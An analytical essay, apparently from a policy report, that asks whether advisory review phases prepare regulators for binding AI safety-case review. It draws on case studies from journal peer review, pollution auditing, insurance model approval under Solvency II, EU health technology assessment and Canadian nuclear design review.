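Scientific journals provide a long record of repeated review without legal consequences. Reviewers read a manuscript, write comments and recommend whether to publish it, but an editor makes the decision. Reviewers often hear little about whether their criticisms were right. Journal review is quite similar to advisory review of a safety case, except that the author may have a career at stake and usually has to answer the comments.

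Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch analysed 14,808 reviews by 1,499 people for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over 14 years, 84 editors had scored the reviews' quality on a five-point scale. *The Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers* (2010) reports that the scores of 92 percent of reviewers got slowly but steadily worse. The Scholarly Kitchen's *That Certain Age* (2011) calls the average decline small but significant. A decline this small, though widespread, does not show that most reviewers became bad at the job.

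Callaham's earlier letter, *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007), is more favourable. He wrote that good reviewers on average keep producing good reviews for many years, though a modest proportion deteriorate and editors need to keep monitoring them. Both findings can be true if most reviewers decline too slowly for an editor to notice. A sceptic can fairly conclude that years of reviewing didn't make these people better, but the record gives no reason to expect their ability to drop sharply during an advisory phase of a year or two.

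Age could explain part of the decline. According to Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010), Callaham and McCulloch mention the general decline in mental abilities with age as one possible cause. Experienced reviewers may also have less time because they have become heads of department or work for more journals. Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* notes that the analysis allowed for differences in how strictly editors marked, but each editor may have come to expect more over the years. An editor's score also measures how useful the review seemed when it arrived, not whether the reviewer found the errors that mattered.

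This record has no comparison group of reviewers who stopped reviewing or received regular scores, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of ageing, or show how the same people would have done with better feedback. Ericsson's theory of deliberate practice explains the decline at least as well as the lack of consequences does, because the reviewers repeated a familiar task without working on particular weaknesses.

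Training did little to improve reviewers' work in two trials. In the first, new reviewers for a medical journal worked either with a senior mentor or without one. The 24 mentees and 22 other reviewers wrote 490 reviews. Both groups started with similar scores, 3.5 and 3.4 out of 5, and mentoring didn't improve the mentees' later reviews. In a larger randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal*, Schroter and colleagues (2004) found that short training courses made only a slight difference.

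Because they used random assignment, these trials are better evidence about training than the long record is about experience. But they tested only limited help, and neither gave reviewers prompt feedback, over years, on how they scored on cases with known faults. Previous experience is also an unreliable guide to ability. When researchers looked for traits that predicted good medical reviewers, those who had finished their training less than ten years earlier did somewhat better, as did those at university-run hospitals, but all the predictors were weak. An AI agency would therefore do better to test its reviewers directly than to infer their skill from their years of service or the courses they have attended.

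### Pollution auditors who had reason to mislead

A reviewer may find a fault and not report it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where many factories have to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, some factories kept this arrangement, while others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of these factories, a procedure called back-checking.

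Under the normal arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers assigned factories to the new arrangement at random, so the difference is good evidence that the package of changes caused the improvement, though it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

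The auditors' main problem seems to have been dishonesty rather than lack of skill. An incompetent auditor would sometimes report too much pollution and sometimes too little, so when readings gather just below the limit, the auditor probably knows which number the factory wants. Choosing auditors at random and paying them centrally teaches them nothing about measuring smoke, but it removes the reward for pleasing the factory, which training alone would have left in place. Back-checks could have both deterred false reports and taught auditors something, since an auditor who learns that a reading was wrong can correct the method.

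The false reports went to a state regulator that could penalise factories, so a lack of consequences can't explain them. The regulator's power to penalise made a false report valuable. The same could happen when AI review becomes binding. A developer gains little from a flattering advisory review, but a favourable report that opens the US market could be worth billions of dollars. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, making review binding could make reports less accurate, even with equally skilled evaluators.

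The advisory phase can hide this weakness, because evaluators who report honestly when little depends on the result have not yet been tempted to do otherwise. It can also make dishonesty look like poor skill. Suppose an evaluator finds nine serious faults in ten models but reports only three because it hopes for more work from the developers. Someone who reads only the reports and later learns of the other six faults will conclude that the evaluator missed them. More practice cases would waste money, but a back-check by a team that the developer didn't choose could reveal what happened.

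### Audit firms before and after public inspection

Auditors of company accounts in the United States went through a change much like the one in the staged plans. Until the early 2000s, their profession largely regulated itself, and audit firms reviewed the quality of one another's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from this work.

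Lennox and Pittman (2010) examined whether companies treated the reports as a useful signal when choosing an auditor, and concluded that the public knew less about the quality of audit firms after the board's inspectors, who have legal powers, replaced peer reviewers. Peer reviewers had published an overall opinion on each firm's quality controls. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects them within 12 months.

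This is weak evidence about the inspectors' skill. They may have found more than the peer reviewers did, and firms may have improved their work to keep the criticisms secret. Companies' choices also depend on price and on how easily a company can change auditors, so they are an indirect measure. And because the inspectors' independence, legal powers and publication rules all changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of legal force. The secrecy rules alone could explain the loss of public information.

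An AI developer has more reason to fight the publication of findings if it could lose its licence over them, and a regulator may agree to secrecy in exchange for quick repairs. Outside researchers would have less chance to point out what the reviewers had missed. An advisory body that publishes its findings could therefore give its staff better feedback than a more powerful regulator that keeps its findings confidential. The OpenAI plan would keep some of this benefit, because the developer would have to publish the evaluators' findings and its own response.

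### Experience, time, feedback and legal force

In all these records, it is easy to attribute the effects of one cause to another. The table lists the main change each study tracked and what could be confused with it.

| Reviewers | Main change | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA officials | closeness to a deadline | more difficult drugs |
| Patent examiners | less time after promotion | higher rank, possibly less supervision |
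| Journal reviewers | more years of reviewing | age, other duties, lack of scored feedback |
| Gujarat auditors | independent assignment and pay, with back-checks | any one part of the package |
| Inspectors of audit firms | public inspection with legal powers | independence and new secrecy rules |

Experience, counted as the number of cases a reviewer has handled, doesn't measure how long the reviewer spent on each one, whether anyone pointed out mistakes, or whether the conclusions had legal force. A new AI regulator could easily change caseload, time per case, feedback and legal force all at once. Suppose its examiners find 70 percent of planted faults in their last advisory year and 55 percent in their first binding year. If the number of cases per examiner had doubled and the agency had stopped telling examiners what they missed, the same drop could have happened without any change in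 legal force. The drop alone therefore wouldn't prove a sceptic's claim that advisory practice hadn't prepared them.

The agency could separate the effects of deadlines and feedback by using closed cases whose faults it already knows. It could randomly give some examiners ten days and others 20, and give scores to only half of each group. If the examiners with 20 days found more faults in the first round, the extra time would be the likely reason. If those who received scores improved more in later rounds, that would be evidence that feedback helps. Comparing new examiners with experienced ones would be weaker evidence about experience, because people who stay in the job may differ from those who leave.

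Legal force is harder to vary at random. An agency could make review binding for some kinds of model a year before others and have the same examiners work on both. Developers would probably prepare better submissions for the binding reviews, so the agency would need to slip copies of comparable closed cases into both kinds of work, or have a second team repeat a sample of the reviews without knowing which were binding. It would also have to keep the time per case and the feedback the same for both, which regulators have rarely done when they acquired new powers.

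## European insurance supervisors: years of trial reviews, then binding approvals

For several years, Europe's insurance supervisors, the national authorities that check whether insurers can pay their claims, reviewed insurers' risk models without legal effect. They then began approving such models under a binding law. That sequence is close to what the staged plans propose for AI, although here too, other conditions changed along with the legal force of the reviews.

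An insurer has to hold enough capital to pay claims after a very bad year. Solvency II, a European Union law that took effect in January 2016, sets the amount so that losses should exceed it only once in 200 years. Insurers can calculate their requirement with a standard formula or with an internal model, their own mathematical model of the risks they face, such as falling share prices or customers who live longer than expected. An internal model can fit an unusual business better than the formula. It can also lower the requirement, which saves the insurer money. But if the model underestimates the risks, the insurer may be unable to pay its policyholders, so the law allows an insurer to use a model only after its supervisor has approved it.

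This work is much like reviewing a safety case. The insurer submits documents to show that its model passes the legal tests, and the supervisor has to decide whether they are good enough, even though the event that matters most is rarely observed.

### Reviews before the law took effect

CEIOPS (2010), the committee that then coordinated Europe's insurance supervisors, published guidance on how to examine models before insurers formally applied for approval. This "pre-application" phase was voluntary, and at the end the supervisor would tell the insurer how prepared it was to apply. CEIOPS stressed that this was "not a pre-approval process". A favourable review did not guarantee approval, and an insurer with an unfavourable one could still apply and conceivably succeed. Supervisors could also change their minds and reject a model they had previously called ready, even without new information.

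The examination could still be detailed. To check how a model handled interest rates, a supervisor might start by asking whether rising or falling rates would hurt the insurer. It could then look at how the model combined this risk with others, where the data came from and how the insurer had chosen its assumptions. If something worried the supervisor, it might read some of the computer code. It could also interview staff about whether they followed the insurer's risk policies and whether senior managers understood the model. The supervisor would send its concerns to the insurer, which could explain its choices or change the model. They would repeat this until they had dealt with every concern.

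CEIOPS expected most of the feedback to be negative. It thought poor practice was often easier to spot than good practice, and that any praise would need so many caveats as to be almost meaningless. For example, a supervisor might be satisfied with the part of a model that covers financial markets, and later discover that the part predicting how many customers will cancel their policies doesn't account for market movements. So supervisors got much more practice at finding faults than at declaring a whole model good enough.

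A formal application differs from a trial review. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which replaced CEIOPS in 2011, sets out the law on formal applications in *General provisions for the approval of full and partial internal models*.

| | Pre-application review | Formal application |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | insurers that choose to | every insurer that wants to use its own model |
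| Timing | a plan for each insurer, with feedback at least once a year | a decision within six months of a complete application |
| Result | a view on how ready the insurer is to apply | approval or rejection, with written reasons for a rejection |
| Legal effect | none | decides whether the insurer may use the model |

The six months start only once the application is complete. The German regulator, BaFin, takes up to 30 days to check this and sends the insurer a list of any missing documents. For models that cover a whole group of companies, EIOPA's *Assessment of the completeness of an application* gives the supervisor 45 days. A pre-application review is a good opportunity for a supervisor to learn which documents it needs, so that it can avoid starting the six months with an incomplete file.

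The trial phase gave supervisors more practice at technical analysis than at the other three parts of reviewer skill. They got some practice at judging what was sufficient and planning their work, but almost none at defending contested decisions, because the trial reviews produced no decisions that anyone could contest.

Insurers had good reason to take these reviews seriously because they expected to need the same supervisor's approval within a few years. It made sense to show the supervisor their real models and fix what it criticised. Developers in a voluntary AI scheme might not know whether binding review would come, or who would carry it out. So even if insurance supervisors learned a lot from their trial phase, AI reviewers could learn less from theirs.

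The guidance also let supervisors assign more staff to insurers whose models were further along. This was efficient, but it left supervisors less time for the weaker models, from which they might have learned more about when to refuse approval.

### Supervisors inspect one another

In 2012, EIOPA organised a check on how the trial reviews were going. It sent a questionnaire to the national supervisors, and three reviewers assessed each reply. Teams then visited eight authorities for two days each and held conference calls of about two hours with 16 more. Six other authorities had no pre-application process.

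According to EIOPA's *Peer Reviews on Pre-application of Internal Models for NSAs and Colleges* (2013), most authorities had struggled to plan the work and assign staff, partly because they lacked expertise. Simple and flexible plans seemed to work best. The authorities differed most in how they reviewed the models. They interpreted the legal requirements differently and used different vocabulary. They also disagreed about how much attention to give the calculations versus how the insurer managed and used the model. Some insurers had to prepare separate sets of documents for supervisors in different countries.

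EIOPA made 31 recommendations to individual authorities. Eleven concerned poor cooperation in "colleges", the groups of supervisors that jointly oversee an insurer operating in several countries. Six concerned a shortage of specialists, and another six concerned the balance between qualitative and quantitative review or how closely to match a review to the size of the risk. Four concerned inconsistent procedures within an authority, and four concerned readiness for formal applications. More practice at analysing models would have done little to fix the most common problem, since an expert supervisor can still fail to share findings with colleagues abroad.

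The reviewers looked at procedures, documents and staffing. They did not give several authorities the same model and compare what each found, so readers can infer little from the results about how well anyone could detect a flawed model. EIOPA did recommend a similar exercise for training, in which its experts would write case studies, send them to the authorities before a meeting and then discuss everyone's answers. This would have shown supervisors where they disagreed, but they would also have needed cases with known faults to find out who was right.

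### More tools, but little shared training

From January 2014, EIOPA's *Guidelines on Pre-Application of Internal Models* (2013) gave all the authorities a common list of points to form a view on. The authorities also had to give insurers continuing feedback and collect the standard formula's figure alongside the model's own.

By then many authorities had changed how they worked, as EIOPA's *Progress Report on the Follow-up to the Peer Reviews* (2014) describes. More than a third of those concerned had written a checklist, handbook or template that turned the law's requirements into questions for reviewers, and another third planned to. Some had built software that recalculated an insurer's results from its own data. Almost all now involved the staff who supervised the insurer day to day, as well as risk experts. But many were only beginning to compare models from different insurers.

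Authorities with more pre-applications had made more of these changes. Those with few or none often thought it too early to act. One would expect this if people learn from practice, but the busier authorities also had more reason to invest in tools and probably more staff to build them. EIOPA also expected more of these authorities, which makes it harder to tell how much the practice itself contributed.

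Only two authorities had shared their training programmes. The rest had difficulties with language, money, staffing or inexperience. Less experienced authorities could attend EIOPA's own courses, but they had little access to what the busiest supervisors had learned from real models. An advisory phase for AI that involved several countries could easily have the same problem, because the one or two testing centres near the large developers would gain most of the experience.

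EIOPA concluded that supervisors' approaches "are converging", but its evidence was thin because it came mainly from the authorities' own progress reports. On two recommendations about working in colleges, EIOPA noted only that nothing in the answers showed any authority failing to comply. It also asked about "pre-visits", which it had listed as good practice. All the lead supervisors of insurance groups said they held them, but they were describing different practices. Some meant a planning meeting, others a chance to learn the basics of a model, and others simply a visit to the insurer.

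### The first approvals in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, then still in the EU, had been running pre-applications for some time when the law took effect. Its regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), is part of the Bank of England. In a speech two months before the start date, Sam Woods, then the Bank's head of insurance supervision, said that the PRA had used the delays in negotiating the law to let firms test their models and get feedback (Woods, 2015, *Solvency II*).

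Firms that wanted to use their own models from the start of the new rules had to apply by 30 June 2015, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Solvency II Directors' update* (2015). Around 20 firms applied. A panel of senior managers considered each application, then a separate senior panel reviewed them all together and made the final decisions. On 5 December the PRA announced that it had approved 19 models. It had met its deadline, but firms had less than four weeks before the new rules applied. Actuarial Post's *ABI response to Sam Woods speech at ABI Solvency II event* quotes the head of the insurers' trade association calling the date "very close" to the start.

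One of the PRA's tools clearly carried over from the trial phase to the binding one. *Reflections on the 2015 Solvency II internal model approval process* (Woods, 2016) describes numerical yardsticks for risks such as losses on bonds and customers living longer, and for how different risks move together. The PRA explained them to insurers in March 2015, before the application deadline. No firm passed or failed on the yardsticks alone. If a model looked weak against one, reviewers examined the model's assumptions. Some firms were using data that didn't match their risks. Others had good reasons for their figures, and the PRA sometimes changed a yardstick after seeing better evidence.

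This is good evidence that a trial phase can leave an organisation better equipped. It is weaker evidence about the reviewers, because the account comes from the regulator itself and because even an inexperienced reviewer with a good benchmark may notice that a number looks odd. Deciding whether the firm's explanation is convincing probably takes more skill, and Woods gives no figures on how often reviewers decided correctly.

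British supervisors had also spent years assessing insurers' capital against the same one-in-200-year standard under the previous national rules. The task had changed somewhat, since they now had to decide whether a model met the legal tests rather than set the capital requirement themselves. But their performance in 2015 may owe as much to those years of binding work as to the trial reviews.

The approval of 19 of around 20 applications could mean that the trial phase had prepared the firms very well, that the PRA was lenient, or that weaker applicants had stayed away. The last explanation has some support, since Woods wrote that a significant number of firms had decided, after discussions with the PRA over the previous 18 months, to take more time over their models and apply in 2016 or 2017. The PRA may therefore have made some of its most important negative judgements in conversations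 during the advisory phase, without a formal rejection.

That helped the firms, which avoided a refusal and could improve their models. It also shows that advisory reviewers can influence what happens when a binding decision is coming. But it gave the PRA little practice writing and defending rejections. The sceptic's complaint that weak cases disappear from an advisory phase can also apply to the first binding reviews. If an AI regulator's staff persuaded every developer with a weak case to wait, the regulator might have an excellent record of approvals and still be unprepared for the first developer that refused to wait.

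### Unequal standards after 2016

By June 2018, 17 national authorities had authorised 212 internal models. *EIOPA made an important contribution to supervision and stability* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) found that supervisors still had very different standards. Some were very strict about approving models, while several others did not tell insurers clearly which modelling practices were unacceptable. Several authorities didn't have enough staff or expertise to supervise models properly. The auditors described convergence in this area as "very limited".

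In one case, a supervisor had approved a model that an insurer was already using. Responsibility was due to pass to another country's supervisor so that the model could cover the whole group. The second supervisor, applying the same European law, demanded significant improvements before it would allow the model in its own market. EIOPA tried to mediate, but the two supervisors could not agree, and the insurer went on using the model only in the first country.

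The Court of Auditors was examining EIOPA, not the national supervisors. Its findings about the supervisors came largely from EIOPA's visits and files, from interviews, and from a survey that 24 of 28 national authorities answered. It did not re-examine a sample of approvals to see which supervisors had been right. Still, EIOPA had little reason to exaggerate the differences between supervisors, since reducing those differences was one of its main jobs.

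EIOPA's optimism in 2014 and the auditors' criticism in 2018 may both have been partly justified. The progress report mostly covered plans, templates and meetings, while the audit also covered what supervisors accepted. Two authorities can fill in the same template and still disagree about whether an insurer's answer is good enough. The trial phase seems to have brought supervisors' procedures closer together without giving them a shared standard for judging answers.

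### Other reasons for the differences

According to the Court of Auditors, some supervisors tried to protect local insurers by allowing them lower capital requirements. These supervisors may have been able to tell weak models from sound ones but approved weak ones anyway, using a threshold that favoured their own industry. As with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, more practice would not have changed that threshold. This could explain the dispute over the group's model, but the first supervisor may instead have missed real faults, or the second may have objected to harmless ones.

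Unequal staffing is another plausible cause. EIOPA had found shortages of specialists during the trial phase, and several authorities were still short of them years later. An authority with too few experts would do less thorough trial reviews, learn less from them, and then have too little time for the binding ones. Its poor decisions would look like a failure of advisory practice, even though the authority had practiced little.

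The repeated delays to the law probably gave supervisors more time to practise but left them less certain about the standard. The EU adopted the main directive in 2009, more than six years before it took effect. In 2010, CEIOPS warned that insurers might have to assess themselves against a "moving target" until the detailed rules were final. Supervisors also started at different times, which left some insurers confused about what they were expected to do. The delays can't fully explain the differences among supervisors, because those differences persisted after the law took effect. EIOPA was also slow to supply common guidance and didn't finish its general handbook for supervisors until April 2018.

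Some differences were deliberate disagreements about what the law meant. One was about whether a model could assume that the volatility adjustment would grow in a crisis. This adjustment reduces the effect of market turbulence on the capital an insurer needs. Woods said that British supervisors and some others read the law as forbidding this assumption, while another group thought it illogical for a model to predict every other effect of a crisis and hold this one fixed. He disagreed with the second view but did not find it incoherent. EIOPA later continued to allow different methods, as long as none resulted in lower capital requirements. Practice would not have settled this question, because someone with authority to interpret the law had to choose.

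No existing comparison group could separate these causes. Authorities that did many trial reviews tended to have larger markets than those that did few or none, and they probably had more specialists. They may also have received more complicated models. If they had made better decisions after 2016, any of these differences could have been the reason. The Court of Auditors did not compare the two groups, and to do so it would have needed an independent way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

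Agreement between supervisors is also a poor measure of skill. If every authority had used the same flawed checklist, their decisions would have been consistent but wrong. Two supervisors who were equally good at telling sound applications from unsound ones would still have disagreed if their thresholds for approval differed. The audit is strong evidence that the trial phase failed to produce common standards, but much weaker evidence that individual supervisors learned nothing from it.

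### Checking whether the approved models were right

Judging the supervisors' decisions requires knowing how accurate the approved models were, and waiting for losses is a slow way to find out. An insurer with an accurate model has a 99.5 percent chance each year of keeping its losses within the model's figure, and a 98.5 percent chance of doing so three years in a row. If the model is badly wrong, and losses exceed its figure once in 50 years on average instead of once in 200, the insurer still has a 94 percent chance of staying within the figure for three years. A supervisor who approved one model of each kind in 2015 would probably have seen no difference between them by the end of 2018.

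Even looking at all 212 models together may not show clearly whether supervisors approved the right ones. If every model were accurate, about one insurer a year should lose more than its model's figure. But insurers own many of the same kinds of assets, so a market crash could push dozens past their figures at once, and several calm years could pass without a single case.

As a faster test, EIOPA invented a realistic portfolio of investments and asked insurers to calculate its risk with their own models. Since the assets were identical, differences between the answers had to come from the models. The Court of Auditors reports that EIOPA considered the variation in the answers unacceptable. The exercise also revealed some fundamental weaknesses, including questionable assumptions about interest rates that made the risks look smaller.

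The models were already in use, so supervisors had accepted some that produced very different estimates of the same risk. This is the most direct evidence in the case that some of their judgements were poor, though an insurer designs its model for its own investments, and the model may do worse on a portfolio chosen by someone else. The test also covered only market risk, and a one-in-200-year loss is uncertain enough for competent experts to disagree about it. Even so, a very wide spread means some models must have been far from the truth.

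EIOPA could not easily investigate further. It had selected the internal models of the five largest insurance groups that used them, which covered 47 percent of all assets under internal models. After more than three years of requests, it still did not have enough information from the national supervisors to assess any of the five. At least two authorities thought that EIOPA was exceeding its powers. In 2016 another authority offered full information about a different large group's model, but EIOPA declined to help because the case was not one of its priorities. EIOPA also had no data on how much capital the models saved insurers compared with the standard formula. Woods later told a parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence submitted by the Prudential Regulation Authority*, that the PRA was reviewing a large number of models and other approvals, and acknowledged that the system took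 a lot of resources.

The test portfolio would have been more useful during the trial phase. Supervisors could have asked insurers to run their draft models on it, and each authority could have said privately which results it would accept. They would have discovered their disagreements before any insurer had an approval to defend. AI evaluators in different countries could do the same by reviewing identical safety cases, some with planted flaws, before their verdicts have legal force. They would learn how far apart their thresholds are and which evaluators can find the flaws. The insurance supervisors' reviews of one another never measured the ability to find flaws.

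## Health technology, nuclear design and medical software: three more trial phases

Reviewers in three other fields have also spent years doing reviews that had no legal effect. European health agencies assessed treatments together for two decades before a law required them to. Nuclear regulators comment on reactor designs before anyone applies to build one. The FDA's five-year pilot for medical software never became binding. In each case it helps to ask what the reviewers practised, whether the same people and methods continued into the binding phase, what was new or hard in that phase, and what the case can't show.

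### Voluntary health technology assessment

When a new medicine arrives, a health service has to decide whether to pay for it. Health technology assessment compares the medicine with existing treatments to find out what it adds. Most European countries have their own body for this work. For more than two decades these bodies also cooperated voluntarily in EU-funded projects, mostly through a network called EUnetHTA. The network developed common methods and wrote joint assessments, which each country could use or ignore.

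In December 2021 the EU adopted a regulation that made joint clinical assessments compulsory from January 2025, starting with new cancer medicines and advanced therapies such as gene and cell treatments. The requirement will extend to medicines for rare diseases in 2028 and all new medicines in 2030. To prepare, thirteen national bodies ran a two-year project called EUnetHTA 21. *Advancing cooperation in Health Technology Assessment in Europe* (Urbina, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the project from the inside. The national bodies wrote 20 guidance documents and 13 templates, and organised themselves much as the regulation would later require, with one committee for strategy and another for technical quality.

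It then tried out the new methods. Reviewers completed full joint assessments of two devices, a drug-coated balloon for the urethra and an implant that stimulates the spinal cord. They also held seven consultations with companies that were developing medicines. They had planned full assessments of medicines too, but no developer submitted the evidence. Instead, the reviewers practised only the first step, agreeing on the questions an assessment should answer, for three medicines that had recently received a favourable opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

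Each question specifies a patient population, an intervention, a comparator and the outcomes that matter, so reviewers call it a PICO. For example, a country might ask whether a drug helps children with a certain mutation more than the drugs its doctors already use. Doctors in different countries use different drugs, so one medicine can require many PICOs.

During the exercises, participants disagreed about fundamental terms, and some had little experience of turning a policy question into a research question. The teams that had done the work explained it to the others and made the guidance more detailed. Urbina and colleagues report that everyone's understanding improved with each round. But they ran the project themselves and give no before-and-after scores, so this is the participants' own impression of what they learned.

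The practice material also matched the later work poorly. The project had completed assessments only of devices, but the first compulsory assessments were of medicines. Devices followed much later. MedTech Europe's *EU Joint Clinical Assessment for medical technologies* (July 2026) reported that member states had recently chosen two heart implants for the first compulsory device assessments. By then three years had passed since the two device pilots, long enough for some reviewers to have changed jobs or forgotten details.

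### What became compulsory in 2025

For each product, one national body acts as assessor and a body from another country as co-assessor. They work while the EMA decides whether the medicine may go on sale. A group representing all the member states must endorse their report within 30 days of the marketing authorisation, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The developer must submit evidence on every question the countries have agreed on.

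This review is only partly binding. Countries must give the report "due consideration", but they still decide what to pay for and at what price. The regulation forbids assessors to state an overall conclusion about a product's added clinical value. They can describe the effects and how certain these are, and national bodies then judge whether that is good enough. A joint assessor therefore works to a legal deadline, with a developer's money at stake, but never has to approve or refuse anything. The case can be used to test whether practice prepared reviewers for technical analysis and for working to time, but not how well they reach or defend a verdict.

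The first report, on tovorafenib (Ojemda), a medicine for a type of brain tumour in children, illustrates the difference. Vidal's *Médicament : publication du tout premier rapport d'évaluation conjointe européenne* (2026) describes a 154-page document built around eight PICO questions. The developer had data for only one, and the main study for that question had no comparison group. The assessors therefore had to consider an indirect comparison, in which statisticians reweight the patients in one study to resemble those in another. The assessors warned of major uncertainties and said that readers should not necessarily attribute the results to the treatment.

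The joint assessors could stop at listing those gaps, whereas someone who had to approve or refuse the drug would have needed to decide whether the evidence was sufficient despite them. The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments* (2026) reports that all the member states endorsed the result. Such agreement is easier to reach when nobody has to agree on what the result means for patients or budgets. National decisions come next, and Germany's Federal Joint Committee, which judges the added benefit of new medicines, has announced in *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln* that it is using the report in its own assessment.

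### The same people, with more work

Many of the people and organisations involved in the voluntary phase stayed on after it. The assessors of tovorafenib came from Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics and Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), according to *One Europe, one assessment?*, an analysis by the British health economics institute OHE. Both organisations had belonged to EUnetHTA 21. Niklas Hedberg, who co-chairs the member states' group, co-wrote Urbina's account of the project. The regulation also required the new group to consider the network's methods when writing its own.

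The caseload has been small. By the end of June 2026, member states had begun 18 joint assessments, of which one was complete, three had been discontinued and 14 were still under way (Barbuto, 2026, *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*). Bodies from 15 countries had served as assessor or co-assessor. Each assessment has two such roles, so the 36 roles averaged 2.4 per country in almost 18 months.

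Six reports had been published by December, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026). The latest, on the ovarian cancer drug senaparib, appeared 19 days after marketing authorisation, compared with 50 days for the report on tovorafenib. Reviewers may be getting faster, but two cases are too few to tell, and one medicine may have been harder to assess than the other.

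Predictions of the workload have been unreliable. CEORL-HNS's *Health Technology Assessment* (2025), a notice from a confederation of ear, nose and throat specialists, reports that at the end of 2025 the member states' group expected to start about 50 assessments of medicines and five of devices in 2026. But Spony (2026), in *HTA Regulation*, counted 13 assessments under way in early February, so at most five of the 18 can have begun between then and the end of June. The group plans to assess 30 to 35 medicines and four to six devices in 2027, according to Digi24's *Noi speranțe pentru bolnavii de cancer* (2026), and the final number will depend on how many companies apply to the EMA.

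If those plans hold and the same 15 countries do the work, each will have about five roles in 2027, roughly three times the earlier pace. Reviewers would have less time for each report, as patent examiners do after a promotion. OHE expects smaller agencies in particular to struggle with staffing and expertise as assessments increase.

### What was new to the assessors

Refusing to continue an assessment was new. Walker of Becaris Publishing reports in *Two discontinued JCAs reveal emerging evidence standards* that two assessments ended because the developers' submissions lacked necessary information. Another ended when a developer withdrew its application to sell the medicine. EUnetHTA 21 had listed incomplete submissions among the problems for which it still had no strategy. It could hardly have practised handling them for medicines, because it never received a submission for a medicine,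 complete or incomplete.

The reviewers nevertheless stopped two assessments in the first year and a half. This counts somewhat against the sceptic's prediction that people who have only practised without consequences will put off unwelcome decisions. But it is easier to say that a required document is missing than that a complete set of evidence is too weak. Many of the assessors had also dealt with companies in their own countries. IQWiG, for instance, has assessed new medicines for Germany's price negotiations since 2011.

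Deadlines have also become less predictable. The EMA completed its review of daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug, in just over 100 days instead of the permitted 210, according to The Brussels Times' *Groundbreaking cancer drug approved in record time under EU reforms*. The joint assessors work in parallel with the EMA, so they had to speed up their own report. A faster EMA review can shorten their schedule by weeks. The FDA's record suggests that the final stage of such a review is the one to watch, but there won't be enough evidence to compare the hurried joint reports with the rest for years.

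### What the assessors say about their preparation

Hedberg gives much of the credit to working alongside more experienced colleagues. In PharmaBoardroom's *A More Structured and Predictable Framework* (2026), he says the experienced bodies led discussions of method and gave others a way to learn. He sees contributions from across the member states, although some people had feared that a few large agencies would do everything. A participant in the first assessment, quoted by Becaris Publishing, said the two teams had learned a great deal from each other. Hedberg and the participant both have an interest in the system's success, and Hedberg says it is too early for firm conclusions.

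If they are right, some of the most useful training came from the binding work. Pairing an assessor with a co-assessor from another country lets a less experienced body learn on a real case while a more experienced one checks its reasoning. An AI regulator could pair reviewers in the same way for its first binding reviews, provided it already had some experienced ones.

Bodies that had taken part in the voluntary years still needed further training. One such body was Spain's medicines agency, which belonged to EUnetHTA 21. In December 2026, almost two years after the compulsory phase began, Europa Press' *AEMPS completa otra fase del proyecto de apoyo para aplicar el Reglamento* reported that the agency had just finished another round of staff training and a pilot of its national procedure for choosing PICO questions. The pilot helped the agency clarify who decides what, and showed that it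 needed flexible plans because the timetables of the joint assessments keep changing. The European Commission apparently didn't expect earlier practice to be enough either, since it included training for national assessors in its 2023 health programme.

For devices, the best evidence comes from Alshaikh, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *The Early Experiences of Health Technology Assessment Bodies*. They interviewed 15 people from 11 national bodies, with an average of 12 years' experience, between January and April 2025, before any compulsory device assessment had begun. All were willing to use joint assessments, but many of their organisations were waiting for further rules before changing anything. Interviewees from smaller systems hoped to build their own capacity by taking part.

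Interviewees worried most about the evidence they would have to review. Several said that device manufacturers submit much weaker evidence than drug companies do, and one described the files as very poor and the data as very scarce. Interviewees also expected the joint reports to arrive at the wrong time for some national decisions. More practice at reviewing would not help with either problem. It might even teach reviewers to expect and accept poor evidence, unless they also saw good submissions.

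These interviews recorded people's expectations and did not measure their performance. Nineteen of the 30 countries the researchers approached declined or didn't reply, and the bodies that agreed to take part may have been better prepared than the rest.

Nobody yet knows how much the voluntary phase contributed to the quality of the joint reports. Comparing reports by assessors from countries that took part in EUnetHTA 21 with reports by assessors from other countries could help show this. The project's thirteen members came from 12 countries, and 15 countries have since taken assessor roles, so at least three had no member in the project. Once there are enough reports, independent experts could check both groups' work for errors without knowing who wrote it. The result would still be uncertain, because the project's members included some of the largest and most experienced agencies in Europe.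 According to Spony, the European Commission has to evaluate the regulation by January 2028. It could commission such a check.

### A reactor's route through Canadian review

Nuclear regulators use early reviews to tell power companies whether a reactor design has a serious problem before they begin preparations to build it, which may take years. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission offers a vendor design review, which the company designing the reactor requests and pays for. In the first phase, the regulator's staff check whether the designer understands Canadian requirements and intends to meet them. In the second, they look for fundamental barriers to a licence. In the third, the designer can follow up on particular subjects. The staff cover 19 topics, from fuel design to human factors.

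The regulator's guide to the process states that a review doesn't certify the design or bind the Commission, the panel that decides on licences after public hearings. The staff advise the Commission but have no vote.

The BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor designed by GE Hitachi, has gone through both stages. Ontario Power Generation is building the first one at its Darlington site, east of Toronto.

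| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Staff begin a combined first and second phase of the vendor design review |
| October 2022 | Ontario Power Generation applies for a licence to construct |
| March 2023 | Staff complete the vendor design review |
| October 2024 and January 2025 | The Commission holds public hearings |
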